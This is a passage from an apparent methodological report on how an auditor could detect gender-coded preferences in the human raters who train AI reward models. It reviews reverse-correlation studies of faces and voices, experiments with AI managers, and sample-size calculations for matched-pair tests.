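4. For each participant, the researchers averaged the coordinates of the faces in each category. They subtracted the feminine average from the masculine one and added a multiple of the difference to the "neither" average.

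If A, B and N are a participant's masculine, feminine and "neither" averages, the final picture has the coordinates

M = N + c(A − B)

A positive c makes the face more masculine and a negative c makes it more feminine. The researchers could move c as far as 8 in either direction before the face became badly distorted, and the changes became obvious at around 4. A classification image from this procedure is therefore a series of realistic faces, which an auditor could show to judges or face-analysis software.

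Only five people did the masculinity task. Their most masculine faces correlated with one another at 0.84 on average, and their most feminine faces at 0.82. For five others who sorted faces as trustworthy or untrustworthy, the correlations were only 0.54 and 0.53. Some of this agreement comes from the "neither" average, which would be similar for any two people who saw the same 300 faces. This affects both tasks, so the difference between them still suggests people agree more about masculinity than trustworthiness. The researchers saw the same contrast when 99 people rated 120 photographs. Shared opinion accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness.

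Nobody outside the team had yet scored the faces. Judges did so in a larger follow-up published in 2025, and *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov) reports the results. The judges rated the faces 0.63 points more masculine for each step towards the masculine end. More usefully for an auditor, they also rated the masculinity of faces from the trustworthiness task. Each step towards "trustworthy" lowered their masculinity rating by 0.33 points, although that task never mentioned gender.

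In another of the studies, participants scored faces generated from their own choices and from other people's. With each step, the faces from their own choices gained 0.45 points in attractiveness, and the others gained 0.27. Both sets gained 0.55 points in masculinity. Raters probably differ little in what they think a masculine face looks like, so an auditor should concentrate on whether they picture an engineer with a masculine face.

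In the most relevant experiment, participants said whom they would trust to fix their car, watch their child or invest their money. Judges then scored the resulting faces on all three questions. The table gives the change in score for each step towards "trustworthy", calculated from the reported regressions.

| What judges scored | Faces made for "fix your car" | Faces made for "watch your child" | Faces made for "invest your money" |
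|---|---|---|---|
| Trust to fix your car | +0.23 | −0.09 | +0.12 |
| Trust to watch your child | −0.39 | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| Trust to invest your money | +0.14 | −0.12 | +0.43 |

Faces that looked more trustworthy with a car tended to look less trustworthy with a child. Gender is an obvious possible cause, and an auditor could test it by having judges score the same faces for masculinity. Whatever the cause, asking about a "trustworthy" AI adviser could produce very different faces depending on what the adviser is for.

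### How many choices the generator needs

Albohn and colleagues recommend at least 300 faces per participant. In one study, each participant sorted 1,000 faces, and the researchers compared the result after every 100 faces with the final result. The pictures changed little after 300 to 400 faces, but the difference A − B kept changing through all 1,000.

The pictures settle sooner partly because each one includes the "neither" average, which reveals little about what the participant thinks masculinity looks like. The final result also includes the earlier choices, so the earlier and final results would grow more alike even if the participant clicked at random. An auditor should therefore look at A − B rather than the finished face, and compare results from separate sets of trials.

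The number of coordinates also matters. A later study used only 512 random numbers per face, each of them 18 times. If those numbers were independent, the worked example for sine-wave noise would give a match with the template of 0.39 after 300 choices, compared with 0.15 for the 4,092 numbers in a sine-wave pattern. People's answers about masculinity were also more consistent in that study, with an average test-retest correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 in two earlier ones. But the generator and the participants had both changed, so we can't tell which was responsible.

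### What the generator adds to the picture

StyleGAN2 was trained on portraits posted online, most of which showed people smiling. In early tests, when too many faces in a set were smiling, the resulting faces also smiled, whatever the participants chose, so the researchers began with neutral photographs. They later retrained the generator on 47,724 neutral faces so they could draw random faces from it directly.

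The most trustworthy faces in the 2022 experiment had toothy grins, although participants had seen only neutral expressions. The researchers suggest that some neutral faces slightly resemble happy ones, and that participants picked up on this. The procedure then exaggerated the resemblance into a full smile.

Gender can enter the image in the same way. In StyleGAN2, a change to one coordinate usually alters several visible features at once, a problem known as entanglement. Suppose a rater thinks engineers have square jaws and pays no attention to hair. If square jaws and short hair go together in the generator, the rater's image of an engineer will have short hair too. Judges would then see a more masculine person than the rater had in mind.

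The original photographs also affect the result. Albohn and colleagues didn't balance theirs by sex, age or ethnicity, and they warn that studies of other questions may need a balanced set. Equal numbers of men and women would help, but if the women in the photographs look slightly happier than the men, a preference for happy faces will still shift the result towards women.

An auditor can measure this effect without human raters by simulating a rater that always chooses the face with the bigger smile, regardless of gender. If the final face looks feminine, the generator and photographs are the cause, and the auditor knows roughly how much femininity to expect from a preference for smiles alone.

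In *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, Gosetti and Jack (2026) describe a method that gives the researcher more control. They use a three-dimensional model built from scans of real people to randomly vary the shape and complexion of an average face of a chosen sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant typically rates about 1,200 faces. They argue that the method avoids entanglement because the researchers set each feature. They propose it for designing the faces of AI agents, but it would also suit an audit of raters.

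In one reviewed experiment, White participants judged the trustworthiness of Black African, East Asian and White European faces that had exactly the same random variations. Black African faces looked more trustworthy to them when the mouth was smaller and the skin around the eyes was lighter than average, and East Asian faces did when the cheekbones were flatter. The participants trusted faces from both groups more when features typical of the group were less pronounced.

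An auditor could apply the same variations to an average man's face and an average woman's face, then ask raters which versions look like competent engineers. If the woman has to look more like a man to seem competent, but the man doesn't have to look more like a woman, that would be good evidence of a gendered standard, and a test using a single androgynous base face couldn't provide it.

Psychologists continue to use generators for stereotype research. For example, *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations* (Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to images of people with mental illnesses. But raters of generated images usually judge whole scenes, where clothes, posture and background may matter more than the face. A random change to a picture of a surgeon can turn the scalpel into a pen, and a rater may reject the picture for that reason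 without having any view about surgeons' gender. The auditor would probably do better to vary a few chosen details of the scene, as with text.

### Voices with random intonation

The auditor can alter a recording to change how someone speaks while keeping the words the same. Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018) did this in *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, with recordings of a man and a woman saying "bonjour". They first flattened the pitch of each recording, then raised or lowered it by random amounts at six moments, with a standard deviation of 70 cents (0.7 of a semitone). The software filled in the pitch between these points, so the result still sounded like natural speech.

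Listeners heard two versions of the word at a time. One group of 21 chose the version that sounded more dominant, and another group of 23 chose the one that sounded more trustworthy. Each listener heard about 700 pairs in the man's voice and 700 in the woman's, on different days. The researchers subtracted the average pitch pattern of the rejected versions from that of the chosen ones.

The result is a line showing how pitch should rise and fall over the word. The dominant "bonjour" was lower overall and fell gradually on both syllables. The trustworthy one rose quickly on the second syllable.

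Six numbers are much easier to estimate than the thousands in a noisy face. In the worked example, an equally consistent listener would give a match of about 0.92 after 100 pairs, so a short session could give a fairly accurate result for an individual rater.

Ponsot and colleagues then applied the patterns to new recordings and asked new listeners to rate them. The dominance pattern made other speakers sound more dominant, though the effect was weaker when they said different words. The trustworthiness pattern did not significantly increase trust, and reversing it reduced trust only for new recordings of "bonjour". Very high voices also sounded less trustworthy than moderately high ones, which doesn't fit a model in which more of a favoured feature always raises the rating.

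Men and women made similar judgements in both tasks, but with only 10 or 11 women in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The speaker's sex had a small effect on dominance judgements. Overall pitch affected them slightly more for the man's voice, and the pitch patterns for the two voices differed at one of the six points. The researchers attributed the second difference to how loudness changed within the two recordings. With only one male and one female speaker, they couldn't separate the effect of sex from other differences between the speakers.

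Other research on pitch and trust is mixed. The review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* reports that some studies link trust to higher or lower pitch regardless of gender, while others find that gender matters. The link between low pitch and dominance seems more consistent, and *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence* reports a strong one for the synthetic voices of AI agents.

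An auditor can't tell from any of this whether raters prefer a man's voice. A change of 70 cents is far too small to make a man sound like a woman, because women's voices are on average most of an octave higher. Listeners also use cues other than pitch. In *Behavioral evidence of a dissociation between voice gender categorization and phoneme categorization* (2014), 18 listeners sorted voices that lay between a man's and a woman's. The voices they called female had higher pitch and a wider gap between two of the vowel's formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. When the researchers gave all the voices the same pitch, the formant gap still separated the voices heard as female from those heard as male.

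An auditor would need to vary overall pitch and formants across the range from male to female, starting from a voice about halfway between. Raters could choose which version sounds more like an expert explaining a medical result. If the chosen voices had, on average, lower pitch and more male formants than the starting voice, the raters would appear to associate medical expertise with men's voices. But large changes can sound artificial, and raters may choose a voice because it sounds more natural. To account for this, the auditor should have separate listeners score the versions for naturalness.

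Longer clips raise another problem, because nobody knows whether a pattern found for one word would stretch across a sentence or repeat on each word, a question Ponsot and colleagues leave open. *Mmm whatcha say?* (2024) randomised the pitch and speaking rate of a phrase over 250 trials, but its listeners reported which of two similar words they heard, such as "pill" or "peel", not what the speaker seemed like.

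### Named features instead of noise for text

Text has no equivalent of a blurry, neutral face. Any reply already has a tone and a level of detail, and adding random letters would only make it unreadable. A sentence also has no opposite, as a pattern of light and dark does. Replacing "You should see a doctor" with "You might want to see a doctor" makes the advice gentler but also less urgent. A rater may prefer the first version because it is safer advice.

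Averaging is just as difficult, because the average of 300 replies isn't itself a reply. An auditor could average the numbers that a language model uses to represent the replies, but turning the result back into text would give a new reply with a different meaning. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recovered a rater's template from random changes to written text.

A workable method for text starts with a list of features, such as hedges, an expression of sympathy, an exclamation mark or a direct instruction. The auditor might write one reply about a workplace dispute, then decide at random which features each version includes. Eight features give 2⁸ = 256 possible versions. Raters compare pairs of versions, and the auditor uses regression to estimate how much each feature affects their choices.

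Let aₖ be 1 if reply A has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and define bₖ in the same way for reply B. A suitable model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σβₖ(aₖ − bₖ))

This is the standard reward-model formula, with each reply's score written as a sum of feature weights, so the auditor can read a weight as the amount a reward model would learn to add to the score of a reply with that feature.

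Perception researchers call a similar analysis reverse correlation. In *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*, people judged when an approaching vehicle would reach them. The researchers varied features such as the vehicle's speed, size and loudness, and used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each cue.

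Reverse correlation originally appealed to researchers because they didn't have to guess which features mattered. With text, the auditor has to choose which features to vary and can find preferences only for those. If raters respond to the length of the opening sentence and nobody thought to vary it, the regression won't show this. The method becomes an ordinary experiment with many features, although it can still test them more efficiently than one at a time.

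It also takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference at the usual significance threshold, an auditor needs about 780 comparisons in which the two replies differ on that feature. Someone can choose between two faces in a couple of seconds, but reading two replies might take a minute, so the comparisons would take about 13 hours. One rater can't reasonably do that many, so the auditor would have to combine many raters' choices and would learn mostly about the group.

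### When masculine wording sounds more confident

Features of real replies tend to occur together. Suppose that wording people associate with men has a correlation of 0.6 with how confident a reply sounds. A rater who cares only about confidence will still choose replies with more masculine wording than the ones they reject.

The linear observer model, in which a rater adds up weighted features, shows how large this error is. Let w be the rater's weights, with each feature scaled to have a variance of 1. The average of the chosen features is proportional to how strongly each feature varies with the rater's total. For feature i, this is

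Cᵢ₁w₁ + Cᵢ₂w₂ + …

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j. In matrix form, the average is proportional to Cw rather than w. (This is exact if the features follow bell curves and approximate if they are simply present or absent.) Listing confidence first and masculine wording second, the example gives

C = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1], w = (1, 0), Cw = (1, 0.6)

The average makes it look as though the rater gives masculine wording 60% as much weight as confidence, when the true weight is zero.

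The same problem can hide a real preference. If a rater gives masculine wording a weight of 0.3 and confidence a weight of −0.5, the average for masculine wording is 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0, so the auditor misses the rater's preference for masculine wording.

Regression corrects the error by multiplying by the inverse of C:

C⁻¹(Cw) = w

The correction in effect compares replies that are equally confident but differ in masculine wording. The first rater chooses between those at random, so the weight on masculine wording falls to zero. There are fewer such replies, so the auditor needs more comparisons for the same precision. If confidence and masculine wording have a correlation of 0.6, the number rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56, from 780 to about 1,220. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is more than five.

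Regression can correct only for what the auditor has measured. The next table shows the weight a regression would give to masculine wording for the rater who cares only about confidence.

| How the auditor handles confidence | Apparent weight on masculine wording |
|---|---|
| Averages the chosen replies, with no correction | 0.6 |
| Measures confidence accurately and includes it | 0 |
| Includes confidence scores in which half the variation is noise | 0.37 |
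| Leaves confidence out of the regression | 0.6 |

A rough measure of confidence removes less than half of the error. This matters because the scores would probably come from a few judges or a language model, and neither would be perfectly accurate.

Choosing each feature independently at random is better because it prevents the correlation, but this works only if the features stay separate in the finished text. When a writer or language model makes a reply sound more masculine, the reply may also sound more confident, and the auditor would then record one change when there were two. Before using the replies, the auditor should ask people to score them for both masculinity and confidence.

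The same correction can help with generated faces. Albohn and colleagues made each face from an average of ten photographs plus noise, so features that occur together in the photographs still occur together in the faces. An auditor could have judges score the 300 faces for masculinity, smiling and age, then run a regression on those scores, which might show whether people in the trustworthiness task preferred less masculine faces or happier ones.

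With social judgements, though, there is nearly always a related trait to consider. In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces with Deep Neural Networks*, researchers trained separate models to predict different judgements of faces. When two judgements were correlated among people, the models' weights for them were correlated to a similar degree. They warn that a model meant to predict one judgement may have learned another. Voices have the same problem. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated with a common prosodic signature*, 20 listeners compared randomly altered voices, judging certainty in one session and dishonesty in another, and the two judgements depended on much the same features of speech.

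An auditor also has to decide whether to control for confidence. If people associate a confident tone with men, a rater who rewards it has a gender-coded preference even if they give masculine wording no weight. Including confidence in the regression would then hide part of the preference the auditor is trying to detect. Matched pairs, which differ only in a gender cue such as a name, avoid this choice but can't detect a preference for a confident style. The auditor should therefore report the weight on masculine wording with and without this control.

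## Whether the picture in a person's head shows up in their ratings

Classification images are useful to an auditor only if the association behind them also affects the rater's scores. A rater may picture engineers as men without using that picture when scoring a chatbot's explanation of how much weight a bridge can carry. Nobody appears to have tested whether such associations affect working raters' scores. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on AI managers, some studies that relate imagined faces to other judgements, and a study of people labelling hate speech.

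### An AI manager with and without a face

In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, online participants played a short game in teams of three, trying to spot a robber among five cartoon suspects. An AI manager then appeared to choose the best player, who received an extra 50 pence, but the choice was random. Participants rated AI managers in general before the game and their own manager afterwards, on scales from 0 to 10. They rated competence, trustworthiness, fairness, suitability as a leader and as a teammate, and their willingness to work with the manager again.

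In the first experiment, 1,157 participants read a one-sentence description of a manager who was either good or not so good at solving problems. Only the pronouns indicated the manager's gender, and a third version used "the manager" instead. Gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings.

In the second experiment, 1,348 participants saw a manager's face without a description. The faces came from 152 producers, who had chosen between noisy faces while looking for, say, a highly competent woman or a man of low competence. The researchers averaged these choices into four group images, and blended the male and female ones to make gender-neutral versions. A separate group of 226 judges confirmed that the faces differed in femininity and competence as intended. This time, participants rated managers who looked feminine to them as more competent and trustworthy than managers who looked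 masculine.

The table gives the size of each significant effect as partial eta-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.

| Factor | Text experiment | Face experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing | 0.046–0.075 on all six ratings | 0.059–0.084 on all six ratings |
| High or low competence | 0.006–0.014 on four ratings | 0.003 on competence only |
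| Gender | None | 0.009 on competence, 0.006 on trust |

Gender therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation, even when a face was on the screen. Among winners alone, it accounted for about 2% of the variation in competence and trust ratings. The researchers conclude that bad news largely masked the effect, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect of gender on competence ratings among losers only just missed significance (p = 0.056), and no interaction between gender and winning was significant.

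The researchers had expected bias against female managers, partly because of an earlier version of the same game. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) gave 556 participants a human or AI manager with a picture and, in most cases, a stated gender. Male managers' ratings rose more when they gave a participant the award, and female AI managers' ratings fell the most when they didn't. However, the study compared six kinds of manager separately for men and women and for winners and losers, which left only about 15 people in a typical group of winners, so the averages are rough. The two studies' results point in opposite directions, so an auditor who knew that people picture male and female managers differently still couldn't predict which would get the higher scores.

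### What the faces may have added

The preference for feminine managers could come from the particular faces used. Before the game, the judges had rated the female faces more competent than the male ones (6.61 versus 6.18 for the high-competence faces and 5.74 versus 4.28 for the low-competence faces). The female faces also looked warmer. With only one male and one female face at each level of competence, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of gender from that of a pleasant expression. But expression may not be the whole explanation, because the gap in competence ratings was larger for the low-competence faces, while the significant differences between feminine and masculine managers in the game came from the high-competence ones.

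The low-competence faces were blurrier too. The researchers take this as a sign that people agree less about what incompetence looks like. Participants may also have given lower scores to a face simply because it was blurry.

The main analysis used each participant's own impression of the manager's gender, because participants disagreed about the faces and some saw the "male" one as fairly feminine. But the software randomly assigned only the faces, so liking the manager may have led some participants to see a softer, more feminine face, rather than the other way around. Comparing participants by the face they were shown would avoid this problem, though the contrast would be weaker.

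The questions also differed slightly between the two experiments. Participants who saw a face rated its femininity and masculinity immediately before rating the manager, which could have made them think about gender. They then said how competent the manager "appears", whereas participants in the text experiment judged the competence of the manager's evaluation. Because nobody saw both a face and a description, we don't know whether a clear written account of the manager's abilities would have outweighed the face.

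The biggest gap for an auditor is that participants judged faces made from other people's choices. Nobody checked whether a participant's own image of a competent manager predicted the scores that participant gave. The participants also weren't professional raters, and they were judging a manager that had just given or refused them money.

### Why the result for text matters

Much of chatbot rating is reading text, often with no face, voice or named author. If people ignore an AI's gender when they only read about it, a stereotype that is obvious in a face task could have little effect on most of the labels a developer collects.

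The text experiment isn't strong enough to settle this. I roughly calculate that it had about a 65% chance of detecting a gender effect as small as the one on trust in the face experiment, and about an 84% chance of detecting one as small as the effect on competence. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect of gender differed significantly between the two experiments. The effect could be smaller in text without being zero.

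Pronouns are only one way gender can enter a text. The descriptions used "she" or "he" but didn't change how the manager wrote, so the experiment provides no evidence about raters who prefer a blunt style they associate with men. It also doesn't cover replies about other people, such as a performance review of a named employee.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that stereotypes can affect how people label text. In the study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including women, immigrants and liberals, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. They then read 56 social media posts, seven about each group, and marked which ones were hate speech. For each extra point participants gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, they marked about 3% more posts about that group as hateful.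 Over the whole scale, that adds up to about 23%, roughly the difference between marking four of the seven posts and marking five. Ratings of warmth made no significant difference.

The link was present even though the participants had a written definition of hate speech and had passed checks on whether they understood it. Davani and colleagues excluded 371 others who failed those checks. But the researchers deliberately picked posts on which expert annotators disagreed, and the link would probably be weaker for clearer posts. Political views could also explain part of the link, since they may affect both what someone thinks of liberals and how they read an insult aimed at liberals. And the participants stated their stereotypes openly, so the study doesn't show whether a classification image would have predicted their labels.

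### Prejudice, welfare and trust

Several studies relate prejudice to how people judge faces. In the face-sorting experiments reported in *Biased Allocation of Faces to Social Categories*, more prejudiced people relied more on the negative features of a group's stereotype and less on the positive ones. But the researchers related these choices to prejudice scores, so the results don't show that an imagined face connected the two.

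*Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness* comes closer to measuring individual templates. The researchers modelled what looked trustworthy to each of 206 American students, then did the same for another 386. Students with more anti-Black prejudice or less contact with other groups tended to link typically White features to trustworthiness more strongly. This is good evidence that templates vary with attitudes, but it doesn't show which causes the other.

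Sometimes the attitude almost certainly comes before the picture. *Visualising mental representations* describes a study in which supporters of the US presidential candidate Mitt Romney produced a more trustworthy-looking picture of him than non-supporters did. The supporters presumably didn't support him because of the picture. A rater's image of an engineer could likewise result from the rater's opinions and have no influence of its own on the scores.

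Experiments have tested whether the pictures can influence other people. Brown-Iannuzzi, Dotsch and colleagues (2017), in *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare*, had Americans choose which of two noisy faces looked more like a welfare recipient. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*, the base face blended a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and participants judged 400 pairs. Raters who didn't know where the faces came from saw the average recipient face as more African American, lazier and less competent than the average non-recipient face.

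The researchers then showed both faces to 229 new participants, who believed the images were composites of real applicants. These participants were less willing to give food stamps or cash to the person in the recipient image. A face from the task can therefore affect a decision about the person shown. But the two faces also differed in attractiveness and apparent happiness, so we can't attribute the whole difference to race. The participants also had the picture in front of them, which is easier to act on than one they would have to imagine.

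*Visualizing Minimal Ingroup and Outgroup Faces* (Ratner, Dotsch and colleagues, 2014) had better control over where the images came from because it assigned people to groups at random. Each of 176 students was told that they tended to either overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen. The students then looked at 450 pairs of faces and chose the one in each pair that looked more like an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". New judges rated the average face of the students' own group as more trustworthy and intelligent than the other group's, and other participants trusted it more in a game played for money. Existing prejudice against either group can't explain the result, since the groups were random and meaningless.

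Ratner and colleagues argue that imagined faces help explain why people favour their own group. They showed that group membership affects the face people produce, and that the face affects how much strangers trust it. But they didn't show that students who produced a more trustworthy face also treated their own group better, and an audit needs evidence of that connection.

An auditor who wants to find out which raters tend to favour men needs only a correlation between the raters' images and their scores, whatever produces it. But a developer can reduce the bias by changing how raters picture engineers only if those pictures help cause it.

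### How a real link can look like no link

Even if raters' templates do affect their scores, noise will make the connection look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Noise adds to the variation in each measure but not to what the two have in common, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

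Take a true correlation of 0.4 between how masculine a rater's engineer image is and how much the rater favours men. If the image score has a reliability of 0.3, which is plausible given how noisy individual images are, and the rating score has a reliability of 0.7, the auditor can expect to see

0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% threshold, the number of raters must be about

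3 + 7.85/z², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For r = 0.18, this comes to about 230 raters. The next table shows how that number changes with image quality when the reliability of the ratings is held at 0.7.

| Reliability of the image score | Raters needed if the true correlation is 0.4 | Raters needed if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 0.3 | 230 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 560 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 400 |

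With 50 raters, the auditor would detect the correlation of 0.18 only about a quarter of the time, so a null result from a small audit would give a developer very little evidence that the correlation is absent.

The same correlation would be nearly useless for picking out individuals. If an auditor flagged the half of the workforce with the most masculine images, about 56% of them would also be in the half that most favours men, compared with 50% if the auditor chose at random.

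The correlation can also miss a real effect in a way that more reliable measures wouldn't fix. If every rater has the same masculine template, and it raises their scores for men by the same amount, the raters don't differ and the correlation is zero. People do seem to agree fairly closely about some gendered faces, so the auditor should also check whether raters favour men on average.

### Guidelines, deadlines and the content of the answer

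Raters have much more room to draw on a mental image of an engineer when they decide which reply sounds more authoritative than when they check a chatbot's arithmetic against a known answer. Specific guidelines should generally weaken the image's influence because raters then know what to look for, but a guideline that asks for an "authoritative" tone could strengthen it if raters associate authority with men.

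Research on attention indirectly supports the idea that instructions matter. In *Race Guides Attention in Visual Search*, people searching for negative targets, such as anger or fear, paid more attention to Black faces, and the size of this preference was related to their automatic racial bias. The effect disappeared when the search had a different goal, even though the faces still differed in the same basic racial features. Rating a written reply is a very different task, so a developer would need to test its own guidelines.

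Time pressure may work the other way. *Social Groups Prioritize Selective Attention to Faces* reports that when the main task was demanding, irrelevant faces of another race distracted people more than faces of their own race. On that task, White participants were right 76.6% of the time with a Black face nearby and 82.1% with a White one. On an easy task, the race of the face made no detectable difference. The study had only about 50 participants, and the researchers varied how much people had to process, which isn't quite the same as giving them less time.

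Rushing could also make the link between the image and the ratings harder to detect, even while strengthening it. A hurried rater may rely more on first impressions but also make more careless choices, which make the rating score less reliable. The correlation between the score and the image could then fall even as the average preference for men grows.

The effect of a preference also depends on how close the two replies are in quality. In the earlier reward-model example, a 0.2-point preference between equally good replies raised the favored reply's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points. If the favored reply is already 2 points better, the same preference raises its chance by only about 2 percentage points, from 88% to 90%. Bias is therefore easiest to detect in comparisons between replies of similar quality.

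The link between the picture in a rater's head and their ratings is probably strongest when they score pictures of people, since those contain the kind of features that a face task measures. It should be weaker for a story about an engineer, and weaker still for a reply about tax law. A link found with pictures wouldn't justify conclusions about ratings of text.

### Giving the same raters both tasks

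The missing study would need at least 230 working raters, each doing a face task and a rating task. In the face task, each rater would produce an image of an engineer and, for comparison, one of a typical person. Judges who didn't know the study's purpose would score how masculine each image looked.

The rating task would look like ordinary work, with matched pairs of pictures and texts scattered among other items so that raters didn't notice the two versions. The auditor would calculate how much higher each rater scored the versions with men. A reliability of 0.7 would take some effort to reach. If one matched pair has a reliability of only 0.05, the standard formula for combining k of them gives

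0.05k / (1 + 0.05(k − 1))

so each rater would need to score about 44 pairs, or 88 outputs, for pictures and as many again for text.

Leaving time between the tasks would help keep the choice of engineers' faces from prompting raters to think about gender while scoring. *Racial Assumptions Color the Mental Representation of Social Class* took a similar precaution, measuring people's attitudes toward the poor several weeks before the face task. The auditor could also have half the raters do the face task first and half do it last.

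Raters should also answer a few direct questions about engineers, because the images are worth the effort only if they predict something about the scores that a short survey doesn't.

Testing whether detailed guidelines affect the link between raters' mental images and their ratings would take a much larger sample. Even if the guidelines removed the link completely, reducing the correlation from 0.18 to zero, the auditor would need about 460 raters with guidelines and 460 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing how much each group favours men on average would probably require fewer people, and that difference matters more to the developer.

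Researchers could test for a causal link by adapting the experiment on the invented Group X. They would make up a profession, tell some participants that its members are mostly men and others that they are mostly women, and then give everyone both tasks. This would show whether learning a gender association changes the scores as well as the faces, but it couldn't prove that the association affected the scores through a mental picture. If the descriptions changed the faces but not the scores, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that a masculine classification image reveals biased ratings.

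## Testing the ratings and the trained models directly

An auditor can also look for gender bias without measuring what raters picture. The simplest way is to show raters matched pairs of outputs that are the same except for a gender cue, such as a woman and a man in the same surgical scrubs. If raters favour one gender more often than chance would explain, gender is affecting the ratings. The auditor can then run the same pairs through a reward model and compare the scores.

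### How many judgements a matched pair needs

Raters with no gender preference would pick each picture half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 55/45 preference at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent judgements. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, 0.25 is the variance of a single 50/50 choice, and 0.05 is the distance from an even split. A 60/40 preference would take only 196 judgements, but a 52/48 preference would take 4,900.

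Judgements by the same rater aren't independent, because someone who favours the man in one pair is more likely to favour the man in the next. If each rater gives m judgements and any two of those judgements have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95 and the total rises to about 1,530.

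| Judgements per rater | Raters needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 189 | 940 |
| 20 | 77 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 47 | 4,660 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' true preferences have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. One rater might choose the man 44% of the time and another 66%. Because of these differences, the auditor would need about 40 raters even if each judged thousands of pairs.

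Raters who work under the same conditions may also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so an auditor should recruit from several contractors if possible.

The auditor also needs many different pairs. If all 1,530 judgements concern one picture of a man and one of a woman, raters may choose the man because his face is better lit. Asking 90 judges to compare two group images has the same problem.

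Showing both versions side by side makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious. The auditor can instead mix single outputs into the raters' ordinary work, so that half the raters score the woman's version of an item and half score the man's. If scores follow a bell curve, a 55/45 preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the average scores. Detecting that gap takes about 990 scores, before any allowance for correlation. Each score requires reading one output, and the side-by-side version requires reading 1,568, so hiding the purpose need not add to the raters' work.

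### Pairs that differ in more than gender

It is easy to change "Daniel" to "Maria" in a performance review, but other changes are harder to make cleanly, and work on dialect suggests that this can affect the results. Mire and colleagues gave 17 reward models pairs of texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language. When software had translated the texts into African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher on average. In a second set, people had written the African American Language texts and translated them into mainstream English. Only six models scored those mainstream versions higher, while nine scored them lower and two showed no clear difference. The two sets contained different kinds of text, but awkward machine translation could explain part of the contrast. An auditor who has software rewrite a reply in a "feminine" style could likewise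 end up measuring the effect of awkward wording.

An image generator may not draw the person the auditor asked for. *IMPLICIT-Bench* reports that Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled image when asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Across all kinds of stereotype, the generator followed only 54% of requests for the opposite of its default when that default was strongest. An auditor who trusted the prompts could end up with many "matched pairs" that showed two men.

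### Gender effects in human ratings

*MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how men and women rate speech. It analysed about 39,000 scores from a public collection of clips, many of them from speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. About eight listeners scored each clip's quality from 1 to 5. Men's scores were about 0.10 points higher than women's on average. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst clips and 0.03 for the best.

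The significance tests treated every score as independent, but each listener presumably scored many clips, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence for a general difference between men and women. The breakdown by the speaker's gender matters more to an auditor.

| Listeners | Male voices | Female voices |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.925 | 3.065 |
| Women | 2.822 | 2.964 |
| Difference | 0.103 | 0.101 |

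Men gave higher scores than women to both male and female voices, with no sign that either group favoured its own gender. This difference in leniency, if constant, cancels out when the same person compares two clips. Both groups also scored female voices about 0.14 points higher than male ones. That could be a gender-coded preference, but the clips weren't matched pairs, and those with female voices may have been better.

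Ren and colleagues then trained a model to predict the average score of each clip. Its predictions were closer to the men's scores than to the women's, with a mean squared error of 0.372 compared with 0.430. Ren and colleagues conclude that the averages reflect men's standards more than women's. This is puzzling, because more women than men rated a typical clip, and the overall average in the training data was slightly closer to the women's. Women's scores also varied more, which could make them harder to predict, so the larger error for women's scores doesn't by itself show that the model learned men's standards.

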